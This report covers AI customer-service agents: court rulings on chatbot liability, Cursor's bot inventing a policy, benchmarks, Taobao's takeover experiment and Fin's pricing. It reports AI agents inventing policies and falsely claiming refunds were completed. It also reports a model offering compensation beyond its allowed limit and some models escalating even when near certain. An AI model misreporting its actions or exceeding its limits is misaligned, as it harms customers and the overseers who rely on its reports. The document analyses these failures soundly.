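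Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether customers read it on a page or in a chat. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

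He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Two $10 addition errors in the decision left Moffatt $20 short.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*), and its decisions don't bind other courts. Technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step because earlier cases dealt with automated tools that people had programmed in advance.

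Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a clear contract term, or a warning beside the chat window, would have protected the airline. Rivers also had no evidence of how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, so a company that could show careful testing might do better.

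Air Canada's chatbot may well have been scripted, in which case someone at the airline or a contractor wrote or approved the false sentence. Moffatt's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the technology. Yet people often cite the case as an example of an LLM "hallucinating," or making something up. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an executive who describes it this way. The customer loses the same money either way, but the company has to prevent the error differently. It can correct a scripted reply once, whereas an LLM composes a new one for each customer.

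### Later rulings on chatbots' statements

In Germany, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify over answers its chatbot generated. The company is run by two doctors who appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot falsely said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

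Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no such error. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defense. The judges reasoned that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, since the company had easily stopped the false answers after the association complained. They also held that Aesthetify should have expected people choosing a cosmetic doctor to ask about qualifications, and should have prevented false answers before launch. The company faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims.

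The association didn't have to show that any patient had lost money, so such cases can protect customers who never find out that a chatbot misled them. The judges left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. They also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Sixteen days later a Munich court, LG München I (2026), treated a search engine's AI-written summaries as the operator's own statements.

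DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that Moffatt and the Hamm case may point to courts holding companies strictly liable in effect, even if they took reasonable care. Moffatt doesn't go that far, because Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless. The law firm found no similar US decision as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was partly at fault.

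In China, a general-purpose chatbot invented a university campus and promised a user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim and that the judgment is final. According to Sixth Tone, the court noted that the developer had not authorized the system to make commitments for it. That user had asked about a university the developer didn't run, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own fares, which gave customers a much better reason to rely on it.

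Customers can also talk a chatbot into making a promise. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a Reddit post about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small UK business's chatbot to offer an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply "apparent authority," a doctrine that binds a company to an agent's promise if the company led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent had the authority to make it. That test protects a customer who asks about a refund and believes the answer, but it offers much less protection to one who spends an hour bargaining with a chatbot.

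### Cursor's "Sam"

Anysphere makes Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. In April 2025, Cursor logged some users out when they switched computers. At least one who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam," an AI bot that invented a policy allowing "one device per subscription as a core security feature," as eWeek reports.

The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were canceling. Anysphere doesn't appear to have published how many canceled. Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologized and said users were free to work on several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that the company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labeling AI-written support emails.

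The logouts came from a bug that affected slow connections, but Sam presented them as a policy. A customer who believed the email would have had no reason to report the problem again, so a company that relied on assumed resolutions would have counted the contact as a success.

The human name also gave customers less reason to doubt the answer, much as the aliases of offshore agents hid where they worked. Labeling the bot as AI fixes that, but customers still can't tell from the label which of its answers are false. Cursor's customers exposed the error within days because they compare their experiences in public, while Moffatt, whose chat with Air Canada's bot was private, waited 15 months for a ruling.

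### How an LLM agent comes to state a false policy

An LLM writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and a likely sentence about a company's rules can be false. Companies therefore usually connect the model to a search tool. The tool splits help pages and internal documents into short passages, finds those that best match the customer's question, and adds them to the model's instructions. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces errors but can still fail in several ways.

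The company may have no document that answers the question. Anysphere hasn't explained how Sam produced its reply, but its support pages are unlikely to have covered a bug it didn't yet know about. Many software companies limit how many devices a customer can use, so a device limit was a plausible explanation for the logouts.

The search may also return a passage that is true but about something else. Aesthetify's website advertised that other doctors who worked there, or used to, were specialists. A model that received this passage could easily have called Rick and Nick specialists too. Splitting documents causes a similar error when the software retrieves a rule without the exception two paragraphs below it.

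Companies also have documents that contradict each other. An airline might have a current page, an old FAQ and a note to staff about the same fare. If the search finds only the old FAQ, the model can copy it accurately and still mislead the customer. If it finds all three, the model may combine them into a rule that appears in none of them.

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know," but developers often train and test models in ways that discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know," a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers' rules against misleading users don't solve the problem, because a model can make these errors without any instruction or incentive to deceive.

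A containment target adds to the pressure. Suppose a transfer to a person costs the company $6 and a wrong answer about a refund costs $650. The agent should then answer only if its chance of error is below 6/650, or about 0.9%. But if only one misled customer in 50 pursues a claim, a wrong answer costs the company $13 on average. The company would then save money by letting the agent answer even when the chance of error was as high as 46%, and the other 49 customers would bear their own losses. Fines like those in the Hamm case can narrow this gap, because they don't depend on each customer complaining.

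A company can have people write fixed replies to questions where errors are expensive, and instruct the agent to transfer customers when it finds no relevant document. Aesthetify told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to remove the word from replies. These changes stopped the false claims, but they would also block a true statement that a doctor is a specialist.

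### False reports of completed actions

LLM agents can also be wrong about what they have done. An agent messages the customer and calls tools, such as one that issues refunds, in separate steps. Unless engineers build in a check, its messages may not match what the tools did. If the refund tool returns an error, or the agent never calls it, the agent may still write that the money is on its way, because that is how such conversations usually end.

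The customer sees only the message, so she may not notice for a week or two that no refund has arrived. AOL's agents could earn a bonus by making false promises like this, but an LLM agent can make them without that incentive.

As with bank disputes, the company's software can issue a reference number only once the refund is in its records. The model could still make a false claim elsewhere in the chat, but customers would know to wait for the number.

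### Why fluent errors are harder to notice

When a telephone menu repeats its options or a scripted chatbot asks customers to rephrase, they can easily tell that it hasn't helped. But an LLM's false answers are as fluent as its true ones and usually address what the customer asked. She asked because she didn't know the rule, so she can't easily tell that the answer is wrong.

Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The Hamm judges disagreed and said, without citing research, that many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. Gartner's survey found that few customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, but customers who don't notice an error won't be put off by it. Researchers could test the judges' claim by giving people the same false policy in a recording,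 a scripted reply or an LLM's reply, then counting how many in each group check it before spending money.

Moffatt's chat included a link to the policy, but a link helps only customers who click on it. The company may not notice the error either. A scripted chatbot logs every question it fails to match, while an LLM's false answer looks like any other reply until someone compares it with the policy.

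### Testing agents against a written policy

Companies can catch some errors before launch by testing an agent on simulated customers. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, developed at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of invented orders or flight bookings. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions the agent can't see.

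In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks how much each would save. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database and tells her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. It fails if it says it has returned the bottle but hasn't.

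The original test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The tools enforce some rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as how many bags a passenger can check for free.

Later versions made the job more realistic. τ²-bench adds phone-company tasks in which the customer also has to act, as people do during technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which varies how customers behave and adds remote healthcare. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent works for a bank and has to search 698 documents to find the rules and discover some of its tools.

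### From one attempt to eight

A company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. That works for code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, but a customer asking for a refund can't choose the correct result from several attempts.

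If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ = 0.43, or 43%.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. The estimate for one task is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

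Two agents with the same average can have very different results.

| Attempts that must all succeed | Agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |

If an agent always fails the same tasks, a company can make it safe by having people handle those tasks. This doesn't work for an agent that might fail any customer on any task.

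Real agents fall between the two. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks far more reliably than others.

### Scores in 2026 and what the tests miss

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) reports that the best published results on the bank tasks are about 25% on a single attempt. When researchers gave the models the documents they needed, the best still completed only about 40% of the tasks. So roughly a fifth of the failures came from not finding the right documents. In the rest, the agent failed even when it had the rules. These scores date from March, when τ-Knowledge came out, and newer models have probably improved on them.

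Researchers choose hard tasks, and a needless refusal counts as a failure, just as emptying the wrong account does, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of a bank's customers would get false answers. T-Tech's LLM agent made far fewer errors with real customers, but it answered questions about only one referral program.

The scoring is also sometimes wrong. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) found that τ²-bench can fail an agent for calculating "2+1" when the answer key has "1+2," or for not looking up a product that the simulated customer no longer wants to exchange. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also pass despite breaking the shop's policy by making a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

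Both τ-bench and τ²-bench use text, so they don't include speech recognition errors. Purwar and Choudhary, who work for Sprinklr, a customer service software company, added spoken conversations and customers who know little about the product. Agents were consistently bad at recognizing when to ask for confirmation, although the researchers relied on LLMs to judge this.

The original test would also miss many errors like Sam's. When a customer asks why Cursor keeps logging her out, the agent doesn't need to change any records. If it invents a rule, the database is still correct, and the agent passes unless the task's designers listed something the answer had to contain. The test also leaves out contradictions like the one that misled Moffatt, because Yao and colleagues rewrote each task until the policy allowed only one outcome.

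A company can test both cases with its own documents. It could remove a page, ask the agent about the missing rule, and count how often the agent says it doesn't have the answer. It could then add a page that contradicts an existing one and see whether the agent points out the conflict.

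## Taobao's experiment on handing chats from AI to people

Tests before launch won't catch every error, so some companies also have workers watch an LLM agent's chats and take over when it has trouble. Alibaba tried this in August 2024 on Taobao, its online marketplace in China, in a randomized experiment covering 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Wang, Zhu and colleagues published the results in May 2026 as *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The experiment compared an LLM agent with people, whereas T-Tech's trial compared one with a scripted bot.

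### How the experiment worked

Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024, and most of their pay depended on how many chats they resolved. For the experiment, Alibaba sorted incoming chats into routine ones that its LLM agent could attempt and others that needed a person throughout. Only 5.8% of the chats in the study were eligible for the agent, and more than half of those it handled were about payments.

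Alibaba randomly divided the workers by employee ID. In one group, 302 workers supervised the LLM agent in eligible chats and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled both kinds without it. The researchers compared August 1–14, before the agent's launch, with August 15–31. In its simplest form, the estimated effect on each measure is

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where T is the average for workers with the LLM agent, C is the average for workers without it, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after launch. Subtracting the second group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a sale that brought in more complaints.

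The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days, and how the customer rated the chat from one to five. Customers rated only 17% of chats. They contacted Taobao again after 43% of all chats, so its service left many problems unsolved with or without the LLM agent.

Two algorithms monitored the LLM agent's chats. One checked for signs of frustration, and the other checked whether the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could handle. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over without an alert. In one chat, a customer who had paid 653 for an order complained of getting back only 598. The LLM agent replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. A worker took over, noticed that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

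### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the LLM agent | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Not eligible | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

The percentages for duration are changes in its logarithm, which are close to ordinary percentage changes when small. The 16.8% drop corresponds to an ordinary drop of 15.5%.

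The LLM agent probably didn't solve more problems than people did, and it may have solved slightly fewer. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had little effect on whether customers got their problems solved, which is a little too generous to the agent. The margin of error for repeat contact in eligible chats runs from a drop of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

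### Three kinds of takeover

Workers took over in 65% of the LLM agent's chats, so its containment rate was 35%, even though Alibaba had picked these chats as suitable for it. To see how takeovers turned out, the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats with a similar one handled by a worker without the LLM agent. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the topic, the worker's past ratings, and how annoyed and urgent the customer's first message sounded.

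| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
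| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

The durations are again changes in logarithms, which here differ enough from percentage changes to matter. Chats in which the software detected frustration ran about 50% longer, and chats the agent finished alone were about 48% shorter.

When the AI agent couldn't handle a request and a person took over, the chat took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and they were no more likely to contact support again. A bot's failed attempt therefore doesn't have to make the service that follows worse.

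Customers whose frustration triggered the alarm fared much worse than those in the matched chats, but the comparison exaggerates how much the LLM agent was to blame. The researchers could match chats on how they began, but not on whether the customer would later get angry. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry whoever answers, and angry customers give a rating of 2 while others give 4. The chats with detected frustration would average 2 and the matched chats 3.8, so the LLM agent would appear to have lowered ratings by 1.8 points even if it had done no harm.

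The same problem makes the results for chats the agent finished alone more striking, because ratings fell by 0.858 even though these chats exclude every customer whose frustration the software noticed. There were so many of these chats that they account for about two-thirds of the total drop in ratings. Chats with detected frustration account for less than a fifth, so better handoffs alone would leave most of the drop in place.

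Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in these chats to how the agent communicated, since repeat contact didn't rise. But customers who gave up wouldn't have made contact again either. The researchers mention that failed attempts could make customers question who was answering them, which suggests that Alibaba may not have made clear that the agent was software. Telling customers this at the start might have lowered ratings further, as it lowered sales in Luo's experiment, or prevented some of the annoyance.

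Takeovers that workers started themselves went better than those prompted by frustration. The nine-point gap in repeat contact is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap in ratings could be. Workers may also have chosen chats they thought they could save, which would make the effect of timing look larger than it was.

### Late takeovers and reduced effort

The frustration alarm usually went off late in a chat, after the customer's mood had already worsened. Judging by the researchers' averages, customers had roughly seven exchanges with the LLM agent before a frustration alarm, about three before a technical takeover, and between three and four before a worker stepped in voluntarily.

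Workers also did less once they took over a frustrated customer's chat. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten after other takeovers. An LLM scored the transcripts and rated workers as proactive in 44% of these chats and about 57% of the others. Workers asked for less information and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. The researchers checked the LLM's scores against those of two trained people and found close agreement.

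Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats were beyond saving. Angry customers may instead have left before the worker could do much. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba multiplied workers' pay for ineligible chats by a quality bonus but apparently paid for eligible ones by number alone, so a worker who spent ten minutes calming someone down would have earned nothing extra. But the same rule covered technical takeovers, in which workers did more, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

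Alibaba could test how much timing matters by making the frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of chats. Workers would get more false alarms, but if fewer of those customers contacted support again, the company would know that earlier help was worth the workers' time.

### Better service in the other chats

Supervising the LLM agent also raised workers' ratings on ineligible chats, which the agent never handled, by 0.091 points. During these chats, workers switched to another conversation slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away, compared with an average of 213 seconds across all chats. The researchers think the agent freed some of the workers' attention. The pay rule also gave workers a reason to favor these chats, since good ratings on them raised their pay.

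This small gain outweighed the large loss in eligible chats because few chats were eligible. If both effects stayed the same size, the agent would lower the average rating once it handled more than about 18% of chats, because 0.412 × 18% roughly equals 0.091 × 82%. Both effects would probably change as the agent took on more work, but a company that gives an LLM agent most of its chats can't assume it will get Taobao's overall result.

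A company could instead have some workers only supervise. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend the whole day with customers a bot had already failed to help, and could gradually lose the skills needed to help those customers. The workers who handled the remaining chats would no longer benefit from having fewer chats of their own.

Alibaba gave the LLM agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. That left no comparison group to show whether, after the first 17 days, supervisors improved with practice or grew tired of the work.

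### What newer agents change

The Taobao agent dates from 2024, and newer agents need much less human help. In T-Tech's trial, replacing the scripted bot with an LLM agent cut handoffs by almost half, from 36.7% of conversations to 19.2%. Stoianov and colleagues report that operators' time per customer fell by less, 30.4%. If customers had the same number of conversations with either system, the remaining handoffs took about a third more operator time on average. This is probably because the LLM agent had taken over the easier cases, as many telephone menus do.

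Every customer in T-Tech's trial began with a bot, so the results can't show whether newer AI agents still annoy customers more than human agents do. Repeating Taobao's experiment with a current model would answer that question.

### When to transfer, and how

Taobao's supervisors could read a chat before taking it over, so the handoffs were closer to warm transfers than cold ones. Dada and colleagues built a mathematical model of when a company should transfer a customer and which kind of transfer to use. They treat first-level agents and chatbots as "gatekeepers" who try to solve a problem before it reaches a more expensive expert.

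A human gatekeeper in the model works through a list of possible solutions, each with a known duration and chance of success. After each failure, the gatekeeper can try the next solution or transfer the customer. For a warm transfer, the gatekeeper waits with the customer until an expert is free, then explains the problem. A cold transfer frees the gatekeeper immediately, but the expert has to spend longer on the case. Simplifying the model's rule, a cold transfer earns the company more if

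v × t > e,

where v is what a minute of the gatekeeper's time is worth to the company, t is the number of extra minutes a warm transfer takes, and e is the cost of the expert's extra time after a cold one.

Suppose a gatekeeper's time is worth $1 a minute and a cold transfer costs an extra $5 of an expert's time. If an expert is free and the gatekeeper needs three minutes to explain the problem, a warm transfer costs $3 and is cheaper. If the gatekeeper must first wait four minutes for an expert, the warm transfer costs $7 and the cold one is cheaper. Customers are therefore most likely to have to repeat themselves when the center is busy.

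The model assumes that a chatbot can make only cold transfers. In the model, the bot also tries every solution it has before giving up, because its time costs almost nothing. Taobao's results suggest that this is a poor rule for customers who are losing patience, even if the next solution has a fair chance of working. Kagan's experiments, in which people avoided options that might require a second stage, suggest the same.

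In one of the researchers' numerical examples, adding a bot changes the best use of staff. Human gatekeepers solve 70% of problems at the first attempt and the rest at a second attempt that takes two and a half times as long. The bot solves about 30% of the problems it gets.

| Design | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| No bot; three gatekeepers, who make a cold transfer after one failure | 1.70 |
| The same staff and rule, with a bot | 2.40 |
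| A bot and three gatekeepers who finish every case | 2.70 |
| A bot and one gatekeeper, who makes a cold transfer after one failure | 2.76 |
| A bot and two gatekeepers who finish every case | 2.82 |

Dada and colleagues emphasize that the most profitable design gives customers better service than the company offered before the bot. But the design with one gatekeeper and cold transfers earns only 2% less, and it becomes the most profitable when the researchers raise gatekeepers' wages by 44%. The model therefore shows that better service can be profitable with a bot, but not that companies will choose to provide it. The numbers are the researchers' assumptions, so a company would need its own data to find out which design suits it.

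### How well models judge when to hand over

An LLM agent that decides for itself when to call for help has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a person's time. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on this decision. If a person's time costs L and an error costs W, acting is cheaper only when the model's chance of being right is above

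1 − L/W.

If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the model should act when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The refund example in the previous section used the same rule.

None of the tasks involved customer service. The models predicted, for instance, whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

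The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it would usually act on its own even when it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%. For two other models, the estimate was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when the hint implied near certainty. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold, so a company that switches models could unintentionally change how many customers reach a person.

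Without the hint, models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

Better instructions helped models make the cheaper choice more often. The next table shows how often two models did so when an error cost four times as much as escalating.

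| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| A statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost raised its score to almost 100%, including on a task it hadn't trained on, but only when it was given the hint about its accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and chose the option with the lower expected cost only 48–68% of the time at the same cost ratio. A customer service agent rarely receives such a hint, so the company would have to supply one, for example by having specialists review past chats and calculate the agent's error rate for each kind of question.

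The formula also treats the cost of escalating as fixed, a limitation DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge. If Taobao's late takeovers went badly because they were late, the cost rises with every failed exchange. In that case, an agent that is unsure at the start of a chat should hand the chat to a person sooner than the formula implies.

Systems built specifically for handoffs can do better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an LLM agent that questions customers and routes them to the right help. In tests, more than 90% of its handoffs were appropriate, though it may have missed up to one in ten customers who needed a person.

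*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb separated the decision to escalate from the writing of replies. One model decides whether to call an escalation tool, and a smaller one writes the message but can't start a transfer. On about 1,000 recorded messages, 97.3% of the new system's escalation decisions were correct, up from 96.3% for the old one. In a small live test, the share of replies that the researchers classed as "hard" escalations fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and "soft" ones fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The number of customers who reached staff stayed about the same, so the old system had probably been mentioning transfers that never happened.

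Automated scoring can make an agent's handoffs look worse than they are. Purwar and Choudhary describe simulated phone customers whose SIM card is locked with a PIN, a problem the agent can't fix and should transfer to a person. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the conversations, and they sometimes counted the transfer as a success and sometimes as a failure, even in similar conversations. The scores are least reliable for hard problems because those need more transfers. Training an agent to raise such a score could teach it to avoid transferring customers it can't help, much as a containment target would.

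### Simulated complaints

Tests such as τ-bench check whether an agent follows policy, but a customer can receive the correct refund and still leave angry. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models handle complaints. They built 2,500 scenarios from public conversations on X between customers and 13 customer service accounts, including those of Delta, Hilton and Uber. A language model played the customer and revealed the details gradually. The agents could offer up to $200 as a goodwill gesture, separate from refunds and compensation.

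Another model scored each conversation from one to five on how the agent treated the customer, how clear and credible the process was, and whether the outcome was fair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 did best, with average scores of about 3.4–3.7 across the five industries. All the models scored higher on outcomes than on treatment or process. Depending on the industry, 1–5% of GPT-5's simulated customers left dissatisfied, compared with 33–48% of GPT-4o mini's.

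Many agents offered money before they understood the problem. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply, when customers had revealed only about 19% of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31% of conversations and made its first offer in its second reply in another 48%. Ng and colleagues see these early offers as a shortcut to closing the complaint. A company might welcome them, since a small early credit saved money in the example based on Dukes and Zhu's model.

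In one conversation, a customer had bought a $399 airport lounge membership that she couldn't use on her trip. Qwen3-32B offered her $50, then $200, then $300, which was more than its instructions allowed, and then went back to $200. She said she would dispute the charge with her bank. In another conversation, a customer's hotel booking had vanished. GPT-5 kept asking him for details, including how many times he had clicked "Pay now," and asked another question after he had said he didn't want a long exchange. In both cases, a person could have stepped in several messages earlier, before the customer lost patience.

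Giving agents the full story at the start improved all three scores, so part of their weakness is failing to ask the right questions. A written procedure also helped all four models tested with it, raising GPT-5's average from 3.45 to 3.92. Adding examples of past cases to the procedure removed most of that gain, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the examples with the procedure.

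Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, improved after training on selected conversations. Its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, and the share of simulated customers who walked away fell from 21% to 4%. Its average goodwill offer also fell, from $86 to $45, so larger offers don't explain why more customers stayed.

The simulation doesn't compare models with human agents, and it leaves out companies' policies and records. GPT-5 was also the main judge, although three people who rated 200 of the conversations gave broadly similar scores. The results are good evidence that models differ in how well they handle complaints and can improve, but they don't show whether a company should let an LLM agent handle complaints alone.

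## Paying for AI support by the resolved conversation

Many companies buy their LLM agents from software vendors, and some vendors charge only for conversations that the agent resolves. The company and the vendor then have to agree on what counts as "resolved", because that determines how much the company pays.

Fin is a prominent example. Intercom, which makes customer service software, launched it in 2023 and renamed itself Fin in May 2026, according to MarTech's *Salesforce acquires Fin, formerly known as Intercom*. In September, Salesforce (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of the business, which has more than 30,000 customers.

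### What Fin charges for

Under Intercom's terms as of November 2026, a company pays $0.99 for each chat or email conversation that Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, even with just "Ok thanks." If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges the same price. When a company uses Fin with another vendor's help desk, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours without a reply from the customer.

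Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects that the customer is frustrated and transfers her, or if Fin's last message was a question she never answered. If she returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. But a customer who gets a useless answer and leaves in frustration costs the company using Fin 99 cents, the same as a customer who says thank you. Intercom acknowledges this in its terms and advises companies to set rules for transferring frustrated customers sooner.

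Intercom promises never to charge when a customer asks for a person, but the same page includes an exception. A company can have Fin collect some details before transferring the customer to a person. If the customer leaves without giving them, Intercom charges for a resolution, even though the customer never reached a person.

Intercom charges $1.99 for a phone call if the caller hears at least one answer and the call then ends "for any reason," which would include a dead phone battery. A chat customer can cancel the charge by reopening the conversation, but a finished call can't be reopened, and the phone terms don't mention a deduction for people who call back.

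Intercom also charges for some handoffs. Companies can write step-by-step instructions for Fin, called Procedures. A Procedure that ends in a planned transfer to a person costs 99 cents, while a transfer under a general rule is free. Charging for planned handoffs is reasonable when Fin has done useful work first, such as collecting photos of a damaged parcel for the claims team. Intercom leaves these handoffs out of Fin's resolution rate.

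### The dispute over stepping in

bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a thread on Intercom's customer forum, objected to paying for conversations that human staff had rescued. The user's company makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly creates a line of waiting visitors. When Fin gave a wrong answer, staff stepped in at once. The customer hadn't yet asked for a person, so Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin. To avoid the fee, staff would have had to let the customer try the wrong steps first. During a server outage, each customer whom staff told about the fault cost the company about a dollar.

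Intercom's April 2025 rules went further by allowing it to charge even if the customer had asked a follow-up question and a human answered before Fin could, according to its *Fin resolutions*. The November 2026 terms no longer include that rule.

According to bosbeest, Intercom designed its rules this way to prevent cheating. Otherwise, a company could let Fin solve a problem, have an employee step in before the customer confirmed the solution, and avoid paying. Another forum user suggested that Intercom should not charge when staff step in, and should investigate only companies where this happens unusually often.

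At an event on May 21, 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge. Within two weeks, it retracted this in a reply to bosbeest (2025) in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, calling the announcement "a misstep in how we described how billing works." The user pointed out that the promise had appeared on a huge slide beside Intercom's chief product officer.

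The same user had reviewed four weeks of conversations by hand. Intercom counted 16 out of 40 as resolved, but the user judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of the 16. That leaves seven, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake), compared with Intercom's 40%. The sample is small and comes from a company with unusually technical problems, but other users had the same complaint. One wrote in *Thoughts on Fin pricing* in 2023 that every conversation that ended in silence during a trial could have been a failure, and a reviewer on TrustRadius (2025) objected to paying after correcting Fin's wrong answers.

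A user who had built a tool for checking these bills later complained in bosbeest's first thread that invoices didn't list individual conversations. Intercom's current terms explain how to find each conversation it charged for, so other companies can now repeat the count.

### The bill for a thousand conversations

Suppose the thousand callers from the example near the start use chat instead, and Fin replaces the menu. Assume that Fin gives at least one answer to each of the 700 who never reach a person, that it doesn't detect frustration in any of them, and that none of the 300 transfers is a planned handoff.

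| Customers | Charge per conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 whom Fin helped | $0.99 | $396.00 |
| 180 who gave up | $0.99 | $178.20 |
| 120 who contacted the company again | Nothing if they return to the same conversation, $0.99 if they start a new one | $0 or $118.80 |
| 300 who reached a person | Nothing | $0 |
| All 1,000 | | $574.20 or $693.00 |

The company pays between $1.44 and $1.73 for each problem Fin solves. If the 120 customers start new conversations and Fin fails them again in the same way, the company pays another $118.80. On the phone, the first 700 calls would cost $1,393, or $3.48 per solved problem.

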